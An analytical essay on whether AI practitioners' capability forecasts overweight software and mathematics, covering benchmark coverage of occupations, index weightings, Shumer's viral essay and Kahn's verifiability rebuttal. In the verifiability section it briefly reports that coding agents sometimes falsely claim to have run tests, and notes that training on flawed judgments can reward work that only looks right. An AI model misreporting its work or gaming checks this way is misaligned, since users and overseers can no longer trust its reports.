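# Domain proximity bias in AI practitioners' capability forecasts

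## What would it mean for an AI forecast to lean on familiar domains?

Domain proximity bias is a suspected habit of AI practitioners, the people who research, build or evaluate AI systems for a living. When they forecast what AI will be able to do in general, they may give too much weight to software and mathematics, the kinds of work they know best and can measure most easily. The bias is a hypothesis, and its name is not a standard term in psychology or forecasting. Practitioners spend much of the day around code and see AI write more and more of it. They also compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, very often programming or mathematical problems. A nurse or a family lawyer sees different evidence. Practitioners' exposure to this work might distort their forecasts, or it might give them an early view of what AI will do in other fields.

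A capability forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do by some date, whether or not anyone uses them for it. Many come from AI researchers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and warned that these people are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a broader group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, members of the public and "superforecasters", who are generalists with a measured record of high accuracy. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, also include prediction markets, models that project from computing power and investment, and extrapolation of past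 trends. They name government officials, investors and the heads of AI laboratories as the people who have to plan around the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that six years of AI progress would soon happen in two.

In February 2026, Matt Shumer, who runs the company OthersideAI, gave an unusually plain example of this reasoning in a blog post that spread widely online. He wrote that tech workers had watched AI go from a helpful tool to something better at their jobs than they were, and that this was "the experience everyone else is about to have", in law, finance, medicine and accounting, within five years and probably much sooner. *Will AI replace coders?*, by Vredenburgh and Wong, picks out the description of software engineers as "the first domino". The journalist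 Kahn (2026), in *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers*, objected that software is a special case because of its verifiability, meaning how easily and reliably a machine can check whether work is right. Bad code fails to compile or fails its tests, but no comparable check exists for a legal argument or a treatment plan.

Two other writers came close to describing the bias that winter but did not name it. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan (2026) challenged the old maxim that tasks hard for people are easy for computers, and vice versa. Narayanan argued that researchers who believe the maxim look only at problems their own field finds interesting, and that many of them generalise from success at chess and other closed domains to open-ended ones such as running a company. In *Don’t let your tools distort your reality*, Arango (2026) called coding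 "a very narrow use of language" and said one cannot extrapolate from it to the rest of society, except perhaps to law. Both writers reported impressions of colleagues and engineers, not measurements. Measuring the bias would require a more precise definition of the mistake.

### A general forecast as a weighted sum

Suppose that "general capability" is an average over domains, a domain being a broad kind of work such as software, mathematics, law, nursing or driving. Let cᵢ be the level that AI will have reached in domain i on the date in question. Let wᵢ be the weight that the forecaster gives the domain, and vᵢ the weight that the target of the forecast calls for, with each set of weights adding up to 1. The forecaster arrives at Σ wᵢcᵢ and the right answer is Σ vᵢcᵢ, so the error from weighting alone is

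Σ (wᵢ − vᵢ) cᵢ

The following numbers are invented. A level is the percentage of a domain's tasks that AI can do to a professional standard.

| Domain | Level | Forecaster's weight | Weight the target calls for | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 80 | 50% | 5% | +36.0 |
| Mathematics | 90 | 30% | 3% | +24.3 |
| Office work | 40 | 15% | 52% | −14.8 |
| Physical work | 10 | 5% | 40% | −3.5 |
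| Weighted sum | | 73.5 | 31.5 | +42.0 |

The forecaster has every one of the four levels exactly right and still overshoots by 42 points.

Domain proximity bias can distort a forecast only when AI is more capable in some domains than in others. Both sets of weights add up to 1, so if AI were at 60 in every domain, any weights would give 60. Overweighting software makes a forecast too optimistic if software is ahead of other work, and too pessimistic if software lags. At present, the bias would usually make forecasts too optimistic.

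The formula is somewhat more precise than the data allow. It assumes a common scale, but scores of 80% on a set of programming problems and 40% on a set of office tasks depend on which problems the test designers happened to include. Forecasters also don't write the weights down, so one has to infer them from what a forecaster treats as news, or from how a general forecast moves when the forecast for one domain changes.

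### Four errors that look alike

A forecaster can also be wrong about the levels. If the forecaster expects ĉᵢ where the truth will be cᵢ, the total error includes a second term, Σ wᵢ(ĉᵢ − cᵢ), which is separate from any error in the weights. Much of what looks like overweighting is probably this second kind of error.

Transfer is the extent to which a gain in one domain brings or predicts a gain in another. If the invented forecaster uses the correct weights but assumes that office work will follow software up to 75 instead of stopping at 40, the forecast comes out at 49.7, which is 18.2 points too high. Shumer similarly gives law and medicine full weight but assumes that the gains seen in coding will reach them about a year later.

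A forecaster can reasonably rely heavily on software if capabilities transfer strongly between domains, because evidence from code alone may then reveal a good deal about the rest. A domain can therefore deserve far more weight as evidence than its share of what is being forecast. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) leaves open whether transfer is strong. Scores on nominally different benchmarks rise and fall together, but that could reflect either an underlying general ability or companies buying training data for one domain after another. Anyone alleging bias has to show that a forecaster relies on software more than transfer justifies.

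Misjudging difficulty within a single domain is a simpler error. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median prediction that the best AI system would score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one recent set of these problems soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The experts' forecast was far too low, in their own field, on a question that didn't involve weighting domains. This is evidence against the idea that practitioners are simply too hopeful, but it doesn't bear on the weighting hypothesis.

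Adoption, the actual use of AI for a task, can come long after the capability or never. Kahn confuses the two in arguing against Shumer. The shortage of easy ways to check legal work affects how well companies can train AI to do it, and therefore affects capability. When banks and hospitals won't automate without audit trails, or can't connect an AI system to their old databases, that affects only adoption, and a capability forecast could still be right. Even specialists confuse the two. Sarma and colleagues describe a question put to AI researchers about the full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but Grace and colleagues worded that question to include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

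### The right weights depend on the target

That question is one of a pair, about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). Grace and colleagues define HLMI as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They define FAOL as the point at which every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions include physical work but exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

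An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so HLMI and FAOL should arrive close together, yet the dates by which researchers' pooled forecasts give them a 50% chance are about seventy years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Possible explanations they suggest include that respondents think of physical manipulation when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", and that some respondents take FAOL to mean adoption despite being instructed otherwise. If the guess about physical work is right, researchers give it more weight when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks, even though the two questions are nearly the same.

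Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, and some definitions leave out physical tasks. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), which covers the institute's spring 2026 panel, defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in it. The system is compared with human performance in 2025, and running it may cost up to five times as much as the human labour. This definition excludes physical tasks such as an electrician's wiring. A system that can do the work but costs more than a person could meet it without qualifying as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

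In the invented example, excluding physical work and rescaling the remaining weights raises the right answer from 31.5 to about 45.8, with no change in what AI can do. The word "every" has an even larger effect. An average suits a question such as how much of today's work AI could perform. But HLMI, FAOL and the panel's AGI arrive only when AI can do the last occupation or task within their scope, so the date depends entirely on that occupation or task, and progress in software matters only to the extent that it speeds up progress there. For HLMI, the relevant number in the table is therefore the 10.

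Some forecasts should rely heavily on evidence about software. In a 2025 survey by the AI Digest, forecasters predicted scores on five benchmarks, covering machine-learning problems, bug fixing, cybersecurity, simple computer use and advanced mathematics. As Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains, the benchmarks were chosen out of interest in whether AI could automate AI research, and for that purpose weights of 50% on software and 30% on mathematics might be about right. The difficulty comes in using these benchmarks to judge progress toward high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the respondents' median date for HLMI was 2030 and that their benchmark forecasts had been about right, which "would naively indicate" that HLMI is roughly on track for 2030.

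Epoch AI observes that a person can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still put HLMI decades away because they think benchmarks are a poor proxy for it. In the survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as people who expected it later. A forecaster's accuracy about code and mathematics doesn't show whether they give different domains the right weight. It is also somewhat unclear what the 2030 date refers to, since AI Futures Project interprets HLMI in this survey as superiority at every cognitive task, while Epoch AI takes it to cover every task, seemingly including robotics.

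### How one could tell

A time horizon, a common measure in this kind of evidence, is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, is the main source of such figures and describes the procedure. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them, runs an AI system on the same tasks, and fits an S-shaped curve for the AI's chance of success against the human time. The horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%, so it measures the difficulty of the tasks and not how long the AI works. A two-hour horizon at 50% is an average across two-hour tasks, and success on individual tasks can differ widely from it. Around that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks, always failed on another third,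 and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs, and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. A forecaster who reads the headline time horizon as a measure of general ability is relying almost entirely on one family of work, perhaps without noticing.

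The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. An overall score depends on the mix of questions, so an excellent score on questions about programming benchmarks doesn't measure how well a forecaster judges nursing.

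If practitioners do overweight software and mathematics, the tests they cite for general claims should favour those fields more than the labour market does. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) find that tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks step by step with software tools, are "programming-centric", and attribute this to "methodological convenience". A skewed set of tests creates an opportunity for bias but doesn't prove that forecasts are biased, since a careful forecaster can know about the skew and correct for it.

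Surveys can provide more direct evidence about the weights. If practitioners lean on familiar domains, their dates for general capability should change a lot after a breakthrough in coding and very little after an equally large advance, or disappointment, in care work or construction. Asking them to think through particular occupations first should make their general dates later. The best survey would ask the same people for a level in each domain and for one general figure. With many such answers, researchers could estimate how much each domain counts towards the general figure. This would recover the wᵢ directly, which is impossible from a record of correct and incorrect forecasts.

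Past forecasts should also have been too early for driving, household robots or work with patients, and about right or too late for programming and mathematics. This pattern would only be suggestive, because faulty assumptions about transfer would produce it equally well. Practitioners who gave driving its proper weight would also produce it if they didn't know how hard it is to drive in the rain.

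Several findings would count against the hypothesis. Practitioners might give the same general forecasts as informed outsiders who have no special tie to software. Their errors might be as large, and in the same direction, in familiar domains as in unfamiliar ones. Or capability might rise so evenly across domains that the weights hardly matter, and there is already some evidence of this. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers make more than 60,000 evaluations of AI output on over 6,000 tasks derived from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations and the tasks and activities they involve. They found broad and continuous improvement, with little sign of abrupt jumps confined to a few kinds of task, which counts against the view that progress in code is confined to code. However, the tasks were all text-based ones that a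 language model could attempt, so the study is relevant to the gap between software and office work but not to physical work, which had 40% of the weight and the lowest capability level in the invented example.

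## How much of AI testing is about software and mathematics?

Wang and colleagues made the fullest count of what AI tests cover by comparing tests of AI agents with the US labour market. They matched 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks to the occupations and work activities in O\*NET. They included only benchmarks that required the AI to act in an interactive setting, such as a web browser or a desktop, and had at least some tasks resembling things people do at work. This excludes exams made up of single questions, even when the questions are relevant to someone's job.

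### Matching tasks to jobs

O\*NET sorts work in two ways, and Wang and colleagues used both. The first groups 1,016 occupations into 23 job families, including management, legal work, and "computer and mathematical" work. The second divides work into 41 activities that recur across occupations, such as getting information or guiding and motivating subordinates. The researchers call these activities skills.

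The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the lists and each task's instructions, and asked it to name every family and activity that applied. A task about checking how a company has categorised its expenses, for example, belongs to both finance and office support. Many benchmarks contain hundreds of similar tasks, so the researchers drew tasks in batches of five and stopped when further batches added almost nothing new. They collected 10,288 tasks and 19,179 family labels, nearly two per task.

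Coverage is the share of entries on a list that at least one task touches. Together the benchmarks cover 13 of the 23 job families (56.5%) and 35 of the 41 activities (85.4%). Activities are easier to cover because O\*NET describes many of them so generally that a task done on a screen can count even if most workers do the activity by hand.

A family counts as covered if a benchmark has even one task in it, so coverage doesn't measure the number of tasks. SWE-bench has 2,294 real problems from software projects and covers 3 of the 23 families. GDPval has 220 tasks that professionals wrote from their own occupations, and it covers 11.

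### Where the tasks fall

The tasks are much less evenly spread than the coverage figures suggest. Computer and mathematical work has 8,622 labels in a chart from the study, shown in The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding*. That is 45% of all family labels and, if no task counts twice, 84% of the sampled tasks. Wang and colleagues put this family's share of US employment at 7.6%.

Manual work doesn't explain the whole gap. The researchers had a second language model sort each occupation's tasks into digital and physical ones, and several neglected job families were mostly digital. Management is 88% digital but gets 1.4% of the labels. Legal work is 70% digital and gets 0.3%, or about 58 labels, and architecture and engineering is 71% digital and gets 0.7%. Management looks even more neglected when measured by total pay instead of number of workers. Badly paid, labour-intensive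 work such as personal care also gets little attention.

The 7.6% figure for computer and mathematical jobs' share of US employment is probably too high. The chart shows 5.2 million people in these jobs, and the United States has more than 150 million employees, so the true share should be about 3.4%. A share of 7.6% would imply a total of only 68 million employees, so the researchers may have counted only digital work, but their project page, *AI Agents for Human Work*, gives 92.4% as the share of human employment outside programming. Correcting the figure would strengthen their argument, because 45% of the labels is about thirteen times 3.4% but only six times 7.6%.

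The tests also concentrate on two activities, getting information and working with computers. The Decoder reports 6,840 tasks for working with computers, about two thirds of the sample, and none for guiding and motivating subordinates. Wang and colleagues say the two activities account for less than 5% of employment, but the separate figures they give, 3.1% and 2.4%, add up to 5.5%.

This contrast is weaker than it sounds. The researchers calculated an activity's share of employment by multiplying the number of workers in each occupation by O\*NET's rating of how important the activity is there. The total is divided among 41 activities, so an average pair would get 4.9%. The tests do overemphasise getting information and working with computers, but "less than 5%" makes these activities sound marginal when they are about as important as others. The scarcity of tasks that involve interacting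 with others is stronger evidence of a mismatch, because nearly every job requires it. Only two of the 43 benchmarks are classed as social and two as physical, and together they supply about 7% of the sampled tasks.

Even in the job families that the benchmarks cover, the tasks are often simple. Wang and colleagues measured complexity by grouping AI agents' recorded clicks and commands into meaningful steps and counting the steps. They found few tasks with more than six steps outside computer, business and office work. Only 8.5% of tasks drew on more than three job families, and 27% needed just one activity. A benchmark can therefore include tasks from an occupation without testing much of what makes the job hard.

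### How far to trust the count

People checked a sample of GPT-5's labels, but the paper describes the check in two different ways. In the main text, two annotators reviewed 90 tasks and agreed with the model about 90% of the time. In an appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 tasks from every benchmark and agreed with 92% of the family labels and 93% of the activity labels. Random errors at these rates could not produce the gap between 45% and 1.4%.

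A more serious problem is that the "computer and mathematical" label seems to cover far more than programming. Eight of the benchmarks are about software engineering and eight about science, and together they supply 3,777 of the sampled tasks. Even if all of those received the label, more than half of the 8,622 tasks that have it would have to come from other tests, mostly of web browsing, office software and planning. The appendix mentions a request to build a music recommendation system, which could reasonably be classed as either media or computing. The dedicated software benchmarks supply only 25% of the sampled tasks, so the share of agent testing that is about programming is somewhere between 25% and 84%, and probably well below 84%.

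Counting tasks also gives more weight to large benchmarks. Three of the 43 contain two thirds of the original 72,342 tasks. Sampling about 300 tasks from each of the bigger sets removes most, but not all, of this distortion. ColBench, where an AI works with a simulated partner on programming and design, still contributes 860 tasks, compared with 9 from the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects. Software engineering makes up 19% of the benchmarks and 25% of the sampled tasks, so benchmark size explains only a small part of the skew.

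Wang and colleagues excluded ordinary exams, which might have made the gaps look larger than they are. They acknowledge that many neglected fields already have plenty of single-step tests. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) includes such tests. Hudson, of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, matched 452 publicly reported benchmarks to the same 41 O\*NET activities. The benchmarks cluster around processing information, making decisions and solving problems, and none covers the physical or managerial activities.

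The two studies classified tests differently, so their coverage isn't directly comparable. Hudson assigned whole benchmarks by what they mainly measure, whereas GPT-5 labelled individual tasks with everything they might involve. A task that mentions scheduling a team could count as management under GPT-5's labels and as office software under Hudson's. Neither study supports the idea that older exams fill the gaps.

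Physical tests are scarce partly because of how both studies chose their material. Hudson used a catalogue of published scores for language models, which is unlikely to include many robotics tests. Wang and colleagues looked at robotics benchmarks and kept two. Many of the others don't match an occupation's written task list because they test single movements, such as grasping or pushing, or show the goal in a picture. Roboticists test their machines, but those results rarely enter the scores people use to compare language models.

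Researchers can cover a broad range of work by starting from a list of jobs. *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) has 480 questions about 116 occupations in all 21 major groups of the US classification, allocated roughly by each group's total wages. The answers come from regulators, licensing boards and professional bodies. One question is about the safe concentration of anaesthetic gas when a vet operates on a large animal. A system can know the answer without being able to anaesthetise the animal, so even a knowledge test that covered every occupation would leave most of the physical work untested.

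### What the indexes and release tables contain

A forecaster is more likely to look at a composite index, or at the table of scores released with a new model, than at 43 separate agent benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 components of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores since 2023 into one scale of general capability. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the nine tests in the company's Intelligence Index and their weights. For comparison, the recent release table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* has 14 tests, and the one in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has 40 results.

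The tally below sorts tests by subject. It counts cybersecurity and machine-learning engineering as code, and web search and operating a desktop as office work. It omits six of OpenAI's results because they are alignment tests, and two more because they are composite indexes that would count other tests twice. The figures for the Intelligence Index are shares of its weight, and the others are shares of the number of tests.

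| Kind of test | Epoch Capabilities Index (59) | Intelligence Index (9) | Claude Fable 5.2 (14) | GPT-6 Astra (32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and cybersecurity | 20% | 25% | 29% | 31% |
| Mathematics | 14% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Science and health | 7% | 25% | 14% | 19% |
| Office and other computer work | 12% | 25% | 36% | 22% |
| Social | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Physical | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| General knowledge, language, puzzles, games, other | 39% | 25% | 14% | 25% |
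| Purpose unclear from the name | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Code and mathematics together make up between a quarter and a third of each column, several times their share of employment but well below the 45% in Wang and colleagues' count. Mathematics has almost disappeared except from the Epoch index. FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, appears there four times because the index lists two difficulty levels in both old and new versions. Counting it once would reduce the combined share of code and mathematics from 34% to 30%.

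The only physical test in the four columns is Anthropic's robotics simulation. None of the tests is mainly about dealing with people. The closest is probably HealthBench Professional, in OpenAI's table, which grades a written reply to a health conversation.

Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert questions, could arguably move from general knowledge to science. But no reasonable reclassification would put much in the social and physical rows.

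The companies also choose which results to publish. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) deals with this by keeping only benchmarks mentioned in at least two of five recent release reports, on the assumption that a test several developers chose independently is important evidence of capability. Ignoring version differences, five tests appear in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's tables: FrontierCode, AutomationBench, Terminal-Bench-Science, OSWorld and Humanity's Last Exam. Only FrontierCode is a programming test in the ordinary sense.

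Companies still routinely report coding results when they release a model. *SLR-Eval* (2026) surveyed models from six companies over the year to October 2026 and found 39 releases that reported at least one public coding benchmark. These releases used 26 such benchmarks, 24 of which specify in advance what the program must do and then check whether it does it. According to their public documentation, none tests whether the requested behaviour is a good idea. Even software engineers might therefore feel that the tests leave out much of their work.

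### Counts, weights and code as a tool

A count of components can be a poor guide to what drives an index. In the model behind the Epoch index, the expected score p of an AI system with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A small increase in C therefore raises the expected score by α·p(1 − p) times that increase. The product p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the system gets half the questions right. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which makes the product 0.023. At that score, the test is less than a tenth as sensitive to a change in capability as an equally steep test on which the system scores 50%. Older language tests in the index have the same problem, so the components that matter most differ between generations of AI systems.

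Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes versions of the index for software, mathematics and cybersecurity. Epoch had to add 34 benchmarks to build the cybersecurity version because the general index had almost none in that field. These versions can show when a system is unusually good at mathematics for its overall level, but not whether mathematics has advanced faster than other fields, because Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

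Artificial Analysis comes closer to what a forecaster interested in other occupations would need. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for law, healthcare, finance and other fields, with weights based on how often each capability appears in that field's tasks. However, the finance index gives its largest weight, 30%, to AA-Briefcase, a general test of office projects that is also in the main index. Reweighting makes better use of existing tests, but it can't cover work that nobody has tried to measure.

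Tests on other subjects can also require coding. In AA-Briefcase, the AI works through business problems that unfold over several weeks, using spreadsheets, emails and interview transcripts, and its main tool is a sandbox in which it runs commands and code. Tests in which the AI writes or runs code carry 55% of the Intelligence Index's weight, although the coding category accounts for only 25%. Wang and colleagues concede that better software engineering could speed up other kinds of work, because people use software for so many of them.

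Heavy testing of code is less narrow than the employment figures suggest if AI does office work through code. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI systems, using a correlation that equals 1 when two benchmarks put the systems in the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones, so a system's programming score gives some indication of how it ranks on other tests. But the correlation doesn't show how well any system performs, since systems can rank in the same order on two tests even if they all fail one of them. The comparison also can't cover work that has no benchmark.

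### From test shares to forecasting weights

In an index that combines several domains, each domain has a weight, like the wᵢ in the formula for a general forecast. Anyone who treats the Intelligence Index as a measure of progress across all work gives coding a quarter of the weight and physical work none.

The extra attention to software is easier to correct for than a lack of scores in other domains. Pollsters often interview extra members of a small group, then scale their answers down to the group's share of the population. Forecasters can do the same with coding scores, as long as the scores for each domain are available separately. They can't make this adjustment for care work or construction when there are no scores to scale up.

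A forecaster who relies on AA-Briefcase and a programming benchmark might give software and office work half the weight each and leave out mathematics and physical work. At the earlier example's invented levels of 80 for software and 40 for office work, the forecast would be 60, while the correct figure is 31.5. Leaving out physical work accounts for about 14 points of the error, since the correct figure for non-physical work alone is 45.8. Giving software too much weight within non-physical work accounts for the other 14.

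The Forecasting Research Institute's panel defines AGI without physical tasks, so an index without robots could still suit a forecast of it. But the definition includes managers and lawyers, whose work depends heavily on other people, so the empty social row matters for that forecast.

These counts don't measure how practitioners weigh the evidence. Companies choose the tests in a release table partly to attract customers, and Anthropic markets Fable 5.2 for "your hardest technical work". The skew could also result from practitioners' interests, since people who care most about software are likely to write tests of it. To test whether indexes distort forecasts, an experiment could give one group of forecasters only an index total and another group the same scores divided by domain, with untested domains shown as blank. If the second group gave later dates for high-level machine intelligence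 (HLMI), the way the scores are combined would be part of the problem.

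## Why do AI practitioners put software and mathematics first?

AI tests focus heavily on software, but forecasters who know this can adjust for it. Practitioners also have other reasons for starting from code and mathematics, some of them good. The same observation can often support either a sound inference or a mistaken one.

| Observation | Sound inference | Mistaken inference |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of a programmer's code | AI can do long, complex work with little help | AI can do most work, because examples from coding come easily to mind |
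| Scores in code and mathematics rise fast | Training works well where machines can check the answers | Training works equally well where they can't |
| People who know AI best expect rapid progress | They may have evidence that outsiders lack | Their optimism is all due to evidence, and none of it led them into the field |
| Legal or medical work looks simple from outside | Some of it is routine | An outsider can see all the difficult parts |
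| AI companies use AI to write their own code | Faster AI research could bring gains in other fields | Those gains will come quickly even in fields that depend on slow physical trials |

### Shumer's argument, step by step

Matt Shumer's essay contains most of these inferences. Shumer (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, begins with his own work. He describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to a finished program of tens of thousands of lines. The AI has opened the app, clicked through the buttons and changed what it found lacking. From this experience he reaches a forecast for other professions in four steps:

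1. Other tech workers have watched AI overtake them in the same way over the past year.
2. The change isn't specific to programming. AI is "a general substitute for cognitive work" and gets better at everything simultaneously.
3. Software came first because AI companies worked on it first, so that AI could help to build better AI.
4. Law, medicine and other office work will therefore follow within a few years.

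The third step is missing from the shortened version that Fortune published, but Kahn reports it from the full essay.

Other programmers broadly support the first step. Many engineers told Fortune (2026) that they had stopped writing code and now directed AI systems that wrote it. But they were still building software, so AI had taken over much of the job but not all of it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained to Kahn that Shumer offers no data showing that the latest systems can write whole complex apps without errors.

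The second and third steps are hard to reconcile. If AI improved at everything at once, other fields wouldn't have to wait for companies to work on them. If companies do have to work on each field in turn, one can't tell from success in coding how fast law will follow, because that depends on whether the companies can do for law what they did for code.

Shumer does have some evidence from law. The managing partner of a large firm told him that using AI was like having a team of associates available instantly, and that AI became significantly more capable every couple of months. This is better evidence about law than any programming score, but it comes from one enthusiast among the lawyers who had asked Shumer for advice. Another lawyer, a friend of Shumer's, keeps finding reasons why AI won't work at his firm, but Shumer doesn't say what they are.

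Shumer separates capability from adoption fairly well. He expects licensing, legal liability and long-standing relationships to slow the use of AI, and he expects robots to come later than the automation of office work. He is less careful about the pace of improvement. He tells readers that if AI "kind of works" on a task today, they can be almost certain it will do the task nearly perfectly in six months. This may fairly describe recent experience in programming, but the essay set out to answer whether the same applies to fields like law and medicine.

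### Why code is easy to train on and easy to test

Kahn replies that the way AI companies train their systems makes it hard to do for law what they did for code. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times, a scoring rule rewards the better attempts, and the training process makes similar attempts more likely. For code, a machine can do the scoring. A compiler, which translates a program into instructions that a computer can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. Unit tests check whether small parts of the program produce the right results. A company can repeat this cycle at enormous scale without anyone reading the code. Mathematics has the same advantage when a problem has a known answer or a computer can check each step of a proof.

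Law and medicine have no such automatic checks, so AI companies pay millions to firms such as Mercor, which recruit lawyers, accountants and doctors to judge AI output. Kahn points out that it is much harder to collect enough examples of good work this way.

Checking can also be slow or risky. *Utility Barriers for AI Assistance in Knowledge Work* compares law to programming in English, with the legal system as the machine that runs the program. A programmer can run tests overnight and fix whatever fails, but a lawyer can't try out an argument on a judge beforehand, and a brief that cites invented cases can lead to a fine. The essay makes a similar point about the Covid-19 vaccine. Scientists needed only weeks to design its genetic sequence, so AI might have saved a few days there, but it couldn't have replaced the much longer process of testing whether the vaccine was safe and worked.

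Verifiability therefore depends on how much a check costs, how long it takes, how often it is wrong, and how much harm a failed attempt does. Code and most of the mathematics in benchmarks do well on all four.

Cheap checking also makes a domain easy to benchmark, because a test designer needs a scoring rule just as much as a training team does. Measured progress will therefore tend to be fastest where measurement is easiest, even if nobody has a preference for software. Let gᵢ be the real yearly gain in domain i, and let mᵢ be 1 if benchmarks measure the domain and 0 if they don't. The average gain across the measured domains is

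ḡ + Cov(m, g) / m̄

Here ḡ is the average gain across all domains and m̄ is the share of domains that benchmarks measure. The covariance, Cov(m, g), is positive when the measured domains gain fastest.

Imagine ten equally important domains. Three are easy to check and gain 20 points a year, and the other seven are hard to check and gain 5. The true average gain is 9.5 points. If benchmarks measure all three easy domains but only one of the hard ones, the measured average is 16.25, or about 70% too high, even though every score is correct. Choosing which domains to test at random would fix this on average, but adding more tests in easy domains such as programming would not.

 

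Machine checks can overstate progress even in software. Kahn reports that many developers say AI-written code can pass basic tests and still be inefficient or insecure. Kahn adds that coding agents sometimes falsely report having run the tests.

### The best answer to Kahn

Training AI for law is slower and more expensive without a compiler, but it is still possible. The professionals whom Mercor recruits do by hand some of what a compiler does automatically. Kahn also reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 matched human experts across a diverse range of tasks on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. AI companies achieved those results without a compiler for any of the professions tested.

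Kahn discounts this result because the graders disagree so much. Human experts agreed with one another on about 71% of their assessments, and OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with them on 66%. Kahn likens the grader to a unit test that may be wrong a third of the time. But when the automatic grader and a human disagree, the human may be wrong.

In a simple model, each grader picks the better of two pieces of work, one of which really is better, and graders make mistakes independently. If an expert is right with probability q, two experts agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so 71% agreement implies that q is about 0.82. For the automatic grader to agree with such experts 66% of the time, it must be right about 75% of the time, compared with about 82% for an expert. A majority vote of five experts would be right about 96% of the time. Training uses a very large number of judgments, so random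 mistakes matter much less than they would in a single legal opinion.

The weak point is the assumption that the experts make mistakes independently. Kahn warns that AI work can be impeccable in form but lack substance, and all five experts might miss the same well-hidden error. Training against their judgments could then teach a system to produce work that merely looks right, whereas confident prose doesn't affect whether code compiles.

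Kahn is probably right that other professions will improve more slowly than software for the same effort, and that their scores deserve less trust. But this does not show that progress will stall. Verifiability also varies within a profession. A machine can check whether a cited case exists or whether a tax return adds up, but not whether a judge will accept a new argument, so "law" may be too broad a category for this kind of forecast.

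### Experience and the availability heuristic

Practitioners could also favour software because they can recall examples of it more easily. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often estimate how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they called the availability heuristic. They asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but words are easier to recall by their first letter, and 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. In a related experiment, offering payment for accuracy made no difference.

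Knowing the material well may not help much. Tversky and Kahneman describe an earlier study in which six editors of a student publication judged where in a word pairs of letters from their own writing had appeared. All six chose the beginning too often.

A programmer who has watched AI finish a dozen programs this week can easily recall those successes. The same programmer has probably never seen AI try to calm a frightened patient, and may not notice that such examples are missing. Ease of recall is usually a reasonable guide to how common something is, because common events are easier to remember than rare ones. It becomes misleading when something else, such as a person's job, determines what they see.

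Availability can make forecasts too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when an event seems unique, people construct a story leading to it and judge its likelihood by how plausible the story is. Someone who has thought about AGI for years will have such a story ready. If no story comes to mind, people may treat the event as impossible. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study of people who managed land on flood plains and were "prisoners of their experience", unable to imagine a flood worse than those they had seen. A practitioner who can't picture AI doing care work might forecast it too late for the same reason. Tversky and Kahneman present this part of their 1973 paper as speculation, and none of the paper's ten experiments tested forecasts of technology.

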